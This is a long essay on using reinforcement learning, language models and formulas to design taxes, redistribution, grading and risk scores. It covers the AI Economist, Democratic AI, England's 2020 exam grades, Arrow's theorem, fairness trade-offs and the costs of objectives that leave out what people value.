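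Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in the kind of simple economy the Saez formula assumes, with 100 workers who each make a single decision. The planner's tax schedule closely matched the formula's, and the two did not differ significantly in social welfare. This is probably the most reassuring result in the paper, because it is the only test with a known right answer.

In the larger world the planner did better than the Saez formula. With four workers, it raised the weighted sum of wellbeing by 8 per cent and the product of equality and income by 12 per cent. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also compared it with no taxes and with a version of the American federal tax schedule, on several different maps. The planner scored highest every time, though in one comparison its lead over the American schedule was not statistically significant.

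### Why the formula lost, and how the workers dodged the tax

The Saez tax lost mainly because its formula leaves out how the workers in this world affect one another. In the four-worker version, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When the planner raised that bracket's rate, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income even though the rate didn't apply to them.

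A test of the elasticity shows how much damage the omission can do. Zheng and colleagues estimated e as an economist might, by setting various flat tax rates and measuring how total income changed, and got about 0.87. But when they tried many values of e in the formula, about 3 gave the best results. In the worked example above, with G at 0, raising e from 0.87 to 3 would cut the top rate from 43 per cent to 18 per cent. An economist in this world who carefully measured the elasticity and used it in the formula would therefore have chosen a bad tax.

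Zheng and colleagues helped Saez's formula in the comparison by giving it the best-performing elasticity instead of the measured one. But they also let the planner practice for a billion steps in the same economy in which they then scored it, which no finance ministry can do.

High-earning workers also learned to avoid tax in a way that nobody had programmed. They bunched their income, earning a lot in one tax year and little in the next, to pay less than they would have on a steady income. This works only if marginal rates fall somewhere as income rises. If the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. Bunching raises the total tax if the two rates are swapped, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance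 under the American schedule, where rates only rise.

The planner's own schedule had this weakness. Its highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with much lower rates on either side. The planner in effect allowed some avoidance, because the schedule still produced the best results after the workers had learned to exploit it, but a parliament might not accept that trade-off. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't intuitively explain the schedules, which changed with the map and the workers' starting positions. A minister who proposed such a tax would have to defend it by citing the simulation's results.

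Tacchetti and colleagues make a related political objection. They doubt that any public would accept the planner's marginal rates, which they describe as above 50 per cent at every income level and as high as 80 per cent on low incomes. That description is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' account of low rates in several brackets, and may refer to a different version of the experiment. In any case, high marginal rates on low incomes are less harsh than they sound, because the revenue is shared equally among everyone. A worker who pays 8 coins on an income of 10 and receives 20 back gains 12 coins overall.

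Zheng and colleagues do not endorse the learned taxes for real use, and state that their conclusions are "not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies". They want much wider consultation on how realistic a simulation would have to be before a government relied on one. They also say someone could rig a future version to increase inequality and then present the result as a machine's neutral finding.

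### Democratic AI and the votes of real players

Zheng and colleagues wrote the social welfare function themselves. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted to avoid choosing one, so they trained a system to win votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) used an investment game that four people play for real money. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution scheme divides it among the players. One player always gets 10 coins a round. The other three each get the same number of coins, which is between 2 and 8 in the unequal versions and 10 in the equal version.

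Each of the obvious schemes has a drawback. An equal split returns only 0.4 of a coin for each coin a player puts in, so people stop contributing. The "libertarian" scheme returns 1.6 coins for each coin, which encourages everyone to contribute but leaves the rich player far ahead. The "liberal egalitarian" scheme pays people according to the fraction of their coins they gave. If one player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each and everyone gives everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins and each player receives 6.4. The poor players more than triple their money, but the rich player loses more than a third of hers and will probably give less next time, which leaves less for everybody.

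Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them, including how they voted between two redistribution schemes. A reinforcement-learning system then searched for the scheme that won the most votes from these imitation players. New human players tried that scheme and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the imitations and repeated the process.

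The finished scheme won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal division, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian scheme and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. The last, fairly narrow win disappeared when the players started out very unequal. When one player started with 10 coins and the others with 2, the learned scheme got 47.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. It therefore did no better than a simple rule where inequality was greatest, which is the hardest part of the problem.

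The scheme rewards people mostly for the fraction of their coins they give, as the liberal egalitarian scheme does, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. Koster and colleagues deliberately built the system without a memory, so its payments depend only on the current round and fit on a single chart. The lack of memory probably limited what the system could learn, but it made the scheme simple enough for the players and the researchers to argue about, unlike the AI Economist's tax schedules.

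Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could divide the fund as well as the system did. They trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. When new players compared the two, 63.3 per cent preferred the learned scheme. The human referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributions that were large relative to their means. The referees had much less practice than the system, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced negotiator.

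A majority vote is also an objective, and a scheme can win one by pleasing three players at the expense of the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities in the same way if governments used it more widely. They explicitly reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to implement any such scheme.

### Language models as taxpayers and planners

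More recent projects replace the neural networks with language models, in the hope that simulated people who can reason in words will behave more like real ones. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers, each played by the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters). It draws their skills from American census data and gives each a short biography. Each worker decides how many hours to work, and another copy of the model acts as planner and proposes changes to the tax brackets.

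The planner's instructions include a record of the schedules it has tried and how well they did, together with advice to experiment at first and settle on the best schedule later. The parameters of the models never change. With the full advice, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the benchmark for the best achievable welfare, compared with 63 per cent without the part about settling on the best schedule.

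Karten and colleagues are inconsistent about their main result. In the abstract they claim that the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but in their list of contributions they claim only that it reaches similar welfare, and in the detailed results the Saez schedules do better. With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93 per cent over the current federal rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three brackets.

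Even the name "Saez" is a little misleading for the seven-bracket test. Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single elasticity there, so they varied the language model's schedule in small steps and kept the best version they found. The result is respectable, but it differs from the one in the abstract. It shows that a small language model can find a fairly good tax schedule in a simulation, and that a simple local search starting from that schedule can improve it by about a tenth.

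The large gain over the federal rates also calls for some caution. In this version of the simulation, a language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker can lose half of its wellbeing at once. Much of the 93 per cent gain could therefore come from making dissatisfied workers satisfied. The workers' biographies directly influence the model's judgement. One describes an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", so this worker's dislike of high taxes in the simulation is not evidence about real entrepreneurs.

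Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. With three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about a quarter worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each new schedule. This resembles real politics, but language models are trained on a great deal of writing about majority tyranny, so they might reproduce it even if nothing in the simulated economy causes it.

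*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea with 50 households over 120 simulated months. It reports that its language-model planner scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity than the Saez tax, the American schedule or no taxes, though the planner showed no clear advantage in the first 40 months. Inflation settled at about 8 per cent, which the paper calls healthy because it was stable, but a central bank with a 2 per cent target would consider that too high. The Saez tax kept inflation lowest, but the score did not include inflation.

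Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models governments can buy now, so a current model would probably be better at searching for a tax schedule. There is less reason to expect it to be better at imitating a taxpayer, because a more capable model may be more rational than the person it is supposed to represent.

### From a simulation to a country

Success in a simulation is good evidence that a system can search well. The AI Economist found the right answer where one was known, and it handled interactions and avoidance that the formula ignores. These systems can therefore find a good x once someone has supplied f and W, but we can't tell from scores in the simulation whether f resembles any real country.

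The simulations produce conflicting results about abolishing taxes. In the AI Economist's simulation, it always gives the highest productivity, because people work more when they keep everything they earn. In TaxAgent's simulation, it gives the lowest productivity and pushes unemployment above 10 per cent. The two projects measure productivity differently, one by total income and the other by average wealth, but a finance minister who consulted both would get opposite advice about whether taxes make the country poorer, even though both planners had worked correctly.

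A powerful search can make the effects of a model's errors worse. Suppose a simulation leaves out emigration. A tax schedule that taxes surgeons very heavily will look better than it really is, because no surgeon in the simulation ever leaves. A planner that compares many thousands of schedules and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick one that the simulation overrates, because the error raises that schedule's score. An official who compares four options is less likely to pick a schedule that benefits from the error.

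Democratic AI provides the best evidence on how much the simulated people matter. Koster and colleagues trained a second system in the same way, except that its simulated players had learned only to maximise their own winnings. When everyone started with the same number of coins, real voters liked both schemes about equally. When players started out unequal, the second system paid nearly everything to the three poorer players, which looks like a safe way to win a majority. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, the scheme trained on imitations of real people won 57.2 per cent of the votes. Both systems used the same search and objective, so the second one lost because its simulated players did not behave like real people.

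Imitating real people raises a problem that Tacchetti and colleagues describe as a paradox. A planner needs a good model of how people will behave under its scheme, but people can't show this until the scheme exists. One answer is to go back to real players repeatedly. In another experiment in the review, researchers started with a random redistribution scheme, collected votes, retrained the system and repeated the process. After about seven rounds, they had a scheme that beat strong rivals designed by people. This is feasible in a half-hour game, but a country can't try out seven tax systems, and its taxpayers, unlike most players in an online game, would have good reason to mislead the system while it was learning.

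Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that people change their behaviour when policy changes, because its simulated workers adapt to each new tax. The claim holds for those workers, but the method helps a government only if real taxpayers would adapt in the same way.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later attempt at a more realistic simulation, which applied the AI Economist to the coronavirus pandemic using a standard model of how the disease spreads and a model of how lockdowns affect employment. The system reproduced some of what governments had done, such as responding strongly at first and then relaxing, and it proposed a policy predicted to limit deaths without a great loss of jobs. But matching the past is weak evidence that an untried policy would work, since many different models can fit the same history. The review concludes that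 none of the field's policies are ready for use and that researchers are still demonstrating that the methods can work.

A finance ministry could use such a simulation much sooner to look for loopholes. Officials could write a tax schedule, let simulated taxpayers spend a few million rounds trying to avoid it, and then check whether any tricks the simulation found would work in real life. A lawyer could rule out a false alarm in an afternoon. The simulation wouldn't have to be right about the economy as a whole, and officials would still choose the tax. Real accountants would no doubt find some tricks that the simulation missed, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that the schedule has no loopholes.

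### Could a computer plan the whole economy?

A tax planner chooses seven numbers and lets everyone decide how to work and what to buy. Some people hope that a powerful enough computer could make those decisions too, as Soviet economists did in the 1960s. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Cosma Shalizi's essay on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, examines whether such planning could ever have worked.

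Shalizi started from linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. The planner gives each good a weight, lists the available resources and the ways of turning them into goods, and looks for the most valuable output. For the best methods Shalizi knew, the guaranteed number of computing steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error that the planner is willing to accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

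The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, counting every type of ball bearing and size of shoe. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the number of variables rises to 12 billion, and the solving time rises from one second to roughly a thousand years.

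Accepting a rougher answer doesn't help much. Because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm, a planner who tolerates a mistake of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million halves the time, to five hundred years. Calculating the best prices and letting people trade doesn't help either, since finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan. If the planner split the economy into pieces and solved each one separately, something would still have to coordinate them, because they compete for the same workers and materials. Shalizi points out that the result would look a lot like firms in a market.

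Real production is even harder to plan because it involves fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, so a planner can't run half a flight at half the cost. No known general method reliably finds the best plan for large problems of this kind.

Faster computers change the estimate a great deal, though how much depends on the size of the problem. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, calculated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Better machines and algorithms had together made solving it about 43 million times faster. Another improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes. But Shalizi considered a thousand locations very conservative, and many goods also have to arrive at the right time. If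 place and date together multiply the number of variables by a million, the calculation would still take more than 700,000 years after the same improvement.

Reinforcement learning offers a different way out by giving up the guarantee. Shalizi's formula applies to methods guaranteed to come within a stated distance of the best plan, even in the worst case. The AI Economist has no such guarantee, and it doesn't need the mathematical structure that linear programming requires. Such a system might find a decent plan for an economy too large to optimise exactly, but nobody would know how much better the best plan was. Settling for any plan above a fixed standard may not be easier. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi suspected that a method guaranteed to find one would be about as slow as optimising, because a planner could keep raising the standard and rerunning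 the method until it reached the best plan.

He also made clear in the follow-up that his argument, which counts against a computer that runs the whole economy, applies to little of ordinary government. The obstacle is the size of the problem, so planning works well on a limited problem with good data and a clear objective, and better computers can handle larger problems. A central bank avoids the difficulty because it sets one price and lets the rest of the economy respond, so the argument hardly counts against a computer that helps to set an interest rate. A tax office with seven brackets avoids it in the same way.

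Even with unlimited computing power, Shalizi's planner would have to choose 12 billion weights before starting the calculation. Nobody has an opinion on how many towels in Smolensk are worth one winter coat in Moscow, so officials would have to make up most of the weights.

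## Turning conflicting aims into one objective

Shalizi's planner would need billions of weights. A minister designing a loan scheme may need only two, one for jobs and one for repayments, but these are harder to agree on because people care far more about them than about towels in Smolensk. Politicians often get around this through Coyle's constructive ambiguity, by agreeing on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. Her Brookings essay gives sentencing guidelines as another example. People who think the justice system exists to punish and people who think it exists to reform can accept the same table of sentences, and a judge can apply it without knowing which side is right.

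A learned system that has to work out the best sentence itself needs a definition of "best", which the table in the guidelines doesn't provide. Suppose a man with no criminal record killed a relative in a quarrel and is very unlikely to offend again. A system that minimises reoffending would give him a short sentence, while one that matches the punishment to the harm would give him a long one. The guidelines contain a number that supporters of the two aims bargained over, but the system's engineers have to choose one aim or decide how much each counts.

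Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that the widespread demand for machine learning systems to explain their decisions raises policy questions as well as the technical ones engineers usually focus on. The users of a system have to specify the quantity it optimises, so a full explanation must include what officials wanted when they chose that quantity. Coyle and Weller expect this to expose hidden policy trade-offs, and they think the public may have to debate openly how much weight each aim should get. They also warn that technical explanations will often work only if the organisation using the system is trustworthy and accountable.

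### England's exam grades in 2020

Coyle's main example of a badly defined goal is the grading of students in England during the pandemic. On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including A levels, which decide most university places. Students still needed grades, and five days later ministers told Parliament that exam boards would calculate them and that their spread should follow a similar pattern to other years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a method, which it described in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

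Teachers predicted the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and ranked the students in each class. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. The predictions were generous, and using them would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

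The formula therefore started with the school's past results in the subject. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, and used the result to predict how many of each grade the school would get. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Suppose 20 students at a school take chemistry, and in past years a tenth of its chemistry students got an A and nobody got an A*. Unless this year's group had better earlier results, the top two students get an A and nobody gets an A*, however brilliant the top student is and whatever grades the teachers predicted.

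Ofqual made an exception for groups of fewer than 15 students, where past results are a poor guide. The formula gave more weight to teachers' predictions in these groups and used the predictions unchanged in the smallest ones.

Students received their grades on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Nearly two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered and none raised. The effect varied with the type of school:

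| Type of school | Teachers' grades lowered | A or above in 2019 | A or above under the formula | A or above after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Comprehensive | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form college | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education college | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Coyle's claim that affluent private schools escaped the downgrading because their classes were small is partly right. About 8 per cent of independent schools' entries were in groups small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with less than 1 per cent at sixth-form colleges. But the formula still lowered a third of the independent schools' grades, so most of their students did not escape. Ofqual also found no evidence that the grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students. The students' complaint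 could still be right, because a formula that repeats each school's past results can leave the average gap between rich and poor students unchanged and still be very unfair to an outstanding student at a weak school.

After a few days of uproar, the government gave in. On 17 August it announced that students would get whichever was higher, the teacher's grade or the formula's. In 97.8 per cent of A-level entries, that meant the teacher's grade. The reversal sacrificed the aim that the formula had protected, since the share of grades at A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, compared with 2.4 under the formula. It also did little for equality at the top. The gap between independent schools and sixth-form colleges in grades of A or above was 21 points in 2019, 27 under the formula and 29 after the reversal. (At grade C and above the reversal helped the colleges more,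 partly because more of their students were near that boundary.)

Coyle thought the trouble arose because ministers had never publicly stated their aim of preventing grade inflation, and that statisticians might otherwise have warned them. But the March statement to Parliament did mention the aim, and people did issue warnings. Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) includes one, apparently from before the results, that grading students on their schools' past results would entrench inequality and penalise improving schools. The public did not, however, have the exact formula. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), the regulator Ofqual told schools that it had published a film and a factsheet about the method but would hold back the precise details until results day.

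The government had announced two aims, stable grades and fairness to students, without saying which would take priority. Coyle is right that they conflicted, because nobody could tell from a ranking and a school's history which students would have done better than their school's past results suggested. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is respectable statistically, but university offers often specify exact grades, so a student could lose her place because of a one-grade error.

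Ofqual tested a range of statistical models with outside experts and chose the one that predicted past grades best without systematically affecting groups protected by law, while also considering how easily schools could understand it. Because the formula was not a learned system, the case is evidence about choosing objectives and provides little evidence about machine learning. The same conflict would have arisen with a neural network given the same data and instructions, and people would have taken longer to find out why the best chemist in the school had got a B.

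### Three loan schemes

If the ministers in Coyle's loan example tried to settle their disagreement by choosing weights, they could make a compromise impossible. In an example with invented figures, officials have designed three loan schemes and scored each on the jobs it would save, as a share of 100,000, and on the share of the money that businesses would repay.

| Scheme | Jobs | Repaid | Average of the two | Product of the two |
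|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.595 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.602 |

The employment minister wants A and the finance minister wants B. Both could live with C.

Suppose the ministers give jobs a weight of w and repayments a weight of 1 − w, then add the weighted scores. A gets 0.60 + 0.40w, B gets 0.85 − 0.15w, and C gets 0.70 + 0.16w. A and B tie when w is about 0.45. B wins below that weight, and A wins above it. C beats A only if w is below 0.42 and beats B only if w is above 0.48, so no weight selects C, the scheme both ministers would accept.

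This happens because C falls slightly below the straight line between A and B on a graph of the two scores. In a sense it is right to reject C, because the government could run A in half the country and B in the other half. That would save 85,000 jobs, almost as many as C, and recover 72.5 per cent of the money, rather more than C. But a government often can't mix schemes like that, because it would have to explain why one baker got a loan and another just across the county border didn't.

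Multiplying the two scores selects C, because a low score on either count pulls the product down. The margin is tiny, and A would win if C saved 85,000 jobs instead of 86,000. C wins more clearly under a constraint. If the system has to save as many jobs as possible while recovering at least 70 per cent of the money, A does not qualify and C saves 16,000 more jobs than B. With a minimum of 60 per cent the system would choose A, and with 80 per cent it would choose B.

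Even with equal weights, the choice of scheme can depend on how each aim is scaled. With jobs scored as a share of 100,000, A ranks first. If an official had scored them as a share of 200,000, every jobs score would halve and B would rank first, although the schemes would be the same. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because halving every jobs score halves all three products and doesn't change their order.

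A programmer could defend any of these formulas and might choose one without telling the ministers. Zheng and colleagues scored their simulated taxes with both a weighted sum and a product, and reported the two sets of results separately. A ministry has to adopt a single scheme and therefore needs a single formula, so whoever chooses the formula may also be deciding which scheme the ministry adopts.

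### Arrow's theorem and fairness between groups

A government could try to avoid choosing weights by asking people to rank the options and then combining the rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a serious flaw. His theorem applies to two or more voters and three or more options. It sets four conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group:

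- The rule works for any rankings the voters might have, and its results are complete and consistent, so that if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

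Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. Suppose the employment minister ranks the loan schemes A, C, B, the prime minister ranks them C, B, A, and the finance minister ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. Every scheme loses to another, so the result depends on the order in which the chair calls the votes.

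The problem Arrow's theorem describes does not arise for every set of rankings. If the finance minister had ranked the schemes B, C, A, everyone's ranking would have followed a single scale from jobs to repayments, and C would have beaten both rivals. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a social welfare function can avoid it by adding up how strongly people feel, or how much better off each would be. Someone then has to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's, which is again a value judgement. Arrow's theorem applies to cabinets as well as to software, so it is no reason to prefer either, but it does mean that "let the system aggregate what everyone wants" is an incomplete instruction.

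Fairness between groups causes a similar difficulty for risk scores. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) points out that a designer can choose among several mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with each other. American courts encountered this problem with COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Massive Science, journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. The company behind it replied that the score worked as intended, because Black defendants had a higher rate of reoffending after arrest.

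Both sides could be right about the numbers, as a hypothetical example shows. In one group of 1,000 defendants, 500 will reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 200 will. A score flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. It flags 500 people in the first group, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 40 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in the first group and 800 in the second would not have reoffended, the false-alarm rates are 20 per cent and 5 per cent. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

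The general relation is

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t,

where p is the group's base rate of reoffending, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of future offenders whom the score catches. If v and t are equal for two groups and p is not, the false-alarm rates have to differ. For a score that catches anyone at all, the only exception is one that raises no false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this result in 2016. In the same year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar one for scores that give a probability instead of a simple flag, which can meet all the criteria only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

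Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters most for each decision. However, the mathematics only restricts the numbers, and people can easily read too much into it. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, disputes the common assumption that a formal trade-off, such as the one between accuracy and fairness, directly reproduces a conflict between social values. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A false-alarm rate four times as high for one group as for another is a grave injustice if a high score sends defendants to jail, but it hardly matters if a high score only gets them a text message reminding them of their court date. A court can often reduce the conflict more by changing what it does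 with the score than by changing the score.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

In the cases so far, everyone knew which aims were in conflict. An objective can also leave out something people value because nobody thought of it or could measure it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such omissions do serious harm.

In their model, people value several goods that compete for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The system keeps improving its score for as long as it can. If it ever settles into a stable state, every omitted good will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could use up some of what remained to get slightly more of an included good.

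Their example is a website that recommends videos. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the owners tell the system to maximise those two.

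Suppose the site starts with 2 of each measured good and about 6.8 of each of the others, for a total of 17.6, and that no amount can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, then falls to 14.1, with about 7.1 of each measured good and none of the others. An owner who inspected the site halfway through would have found it better than at the start. Similarly, a successful government pilot doesn't show that the objective is safe, because the damage may come only after the system has made the easy gains.

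The main theorem has a harsher conclusion, that under two conditions optimisation will eventually push total wellbeing below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad, which is usually true when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce. (Formally, for every level u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u is compact.) Second, some good left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. This differs from Goodhart's law, the warning that people learn to game a measure once it becomes a target, because here nobody responds to the system.

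Ordinary policy usually has more protection than the model allows for. A tax planner that may set seven rates between 0 and 100 per cent can't push anything indefinitely, and courts, budgets and elections stop most programmes long before the worst case. The theorem is therefore a better guide to where the harm falls than to how large it is. It falls on whatever the objective leaves out, which in government is often something officials find hard to count, such as how patiently a benefits office treats a confused claimant.

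Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse remedies, one of which is for the system to leave everything its objective doesn't mention exactly as it was. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain, but it is hard to protect many things when nobody has listed them. A more practical remedy is to keep changing the objective. People pick the things they currently care about most, let the system work on those for a while, then look at the world and pick again. This guarantees improvement for a time if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if people remain able to change the objective. If the system might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

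A government could apply this by giving every objective an expiry date. Parliament might set the weights for a benefits system for one year and require the agency to report what the objective left out before anyone renewed it. The agency should base the period on how fast the system acts. A year may be fine for a tax schedule but much too long for an agent that closes 4,000 benefit cases a week.

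### The case for stating aims openly

Vague goals also cause problems. George Dantzig, who developed one of the main methods of linear programming while planning for the US Air Force in the 1940s, had little patience with leaders who claimed to have considered every alternative, because there were far too many to consider. He also could find no direct link between the goals they stated and the actions they took. His method required them to state the goal precisely first. *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, recounts this history and is hostile to optimisation in general, but concedes that governments could learn from him on this point.

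In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) develop the case with a thought experiment about tax. They imagine a country that broadly agrees on reducing economic inequality, which they admit is unlikely. Its politicians define the goal, decide which taxes, exemptions and credits the system may change, and give it detailed data on what everyone earns and owns. Unlike the AI Economist, the system then experiments on real taxpayers, measures how they respond, and keeps adjusting the taxes.

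They worry mainly about what would happen if the system worked. It would pursue equality and sacrifice other things people value, such as individual freedom. It would treat taxpayers as sources of revenue, although many of them see tax as something they owe one another. And because it would learn how to shape people's attitudes as well as their behaviour, it would start to influence the goals it was supposed to take from them. Making the system more transparent or accountable would not remove these problems, since none of them comes from a fault in the system.

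But Mökander and Schroeder also see an advantage. Few people can follow the details of a tax code, but almost anyone can discuss what taxes are for. Politicians have to give the system a formal goal, and citizens can then argue about it. Mökander and Schroeder also note that uneven enforcement has always softened the effect of laws. If a machine applied every rule exactly, people might discover that they had never liked some of the rules, which would be useful to know.

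This is a good argument for stating aims, but a stated aim still has to be formalised. Anyone can debate whether to "reduce inequality", but the system needs a number, and Mökander and Schroeder mention several candidates. One is the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest tenth divided by that of the poorest 40 per cent. The ratio reflects the middle half's income only through its effect on those two shares, so a system that minimised it could tax teachers heavily to support the poorest, and the ratio would only improve. Citizens who had voted for equality might not expect this. Mökander and Schroeder add that the goal would need some limit to stop the system from levelling everyone completely. A public debate about the goal is therefore much more useful if people can see what each formula would do to households like theirs.

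Publishing the goal also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. This is the central point of *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025). Kasy, an economist who has studied how machine learning could help to set taxes, argues that automated decisions produce winners and losers, and that people usually object to a system because they disagree with its objective, not because it failed to reach it. In his view, the people who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy choose the objectives, and everyone the decisions affect should have a say.

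Kasy doesn't think individual rights over data can achieve this. An insurer could learn to predict a disease from volunteers whose privacy it protected perfectly, then refuse cover to everyone with the warning signs, including people who never shared any data. He also doesn't think an election every four years is enough. He suggests panels of randomly selected citizens, like juries, who would meet regularly, hear evidence and decide. He also suggests "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. He believes ordinary people can make these decisions because a system's objective is easy to state even when its workings are hard to explain.

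The exam case supports much of this. The formula did more or less what Ofqual designed it to do. Students understood its priorities within a few days and protested because they rejected them. A panel that included students and teachers from weak schools would very likely have asked in April what would happen to the best chemist at a school with no A* grades, and Ofqual might then have given such students a way to prove themselves.

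Kasy's remedy has limits, though. Arrow's theorem applies to a panel too, because it has to combine its members' views, and a majority on the panel can sacrifice a minority's interests as easily as a minister can. His account also fits risk scores and simulated planners better than language models. He notes that the owners of a language model put their values into it mainly in the later stage of training, when human raters score its answers. A ministry that buys such a model gets an objective that a company has already chosen, and a citizens' panel at the ministry can influence only the instructions the ministry adds.

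### When to spell out the aim

Whether vagueness is worth protecting depends a good deal on whom it harms. In the loan example, both ministers know what they are giving up, and each can walk away. Making them declare how many jobs a million pounds of bad debt is worth could destroy a workable agreement and help nobody. In the exam case, the harm fell on students at weak schools, who had no part in the bargain. The promise to be fair to everyone hid this from them until the results arrived, when they could only protest. Stating the trade-off explicitly in the spring would have embarrassed the government, but it would have been much better for the students.

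Explicit aims also work well where officials make the same kind of decision thousands of times and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. Manley describes a risk score that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed with the University of Cambridge. A dangerous error means releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent offence, and a cautious error means detaining someone who would have done no harm. The designers judged dangerous errors to be worse and gave them more weight, so the score makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. People who disagree with that ratio know what it is and can ask the police to change it. Manley criticises the many designers who leave the weights equal without thinking about it, because equal weights need a justification too.

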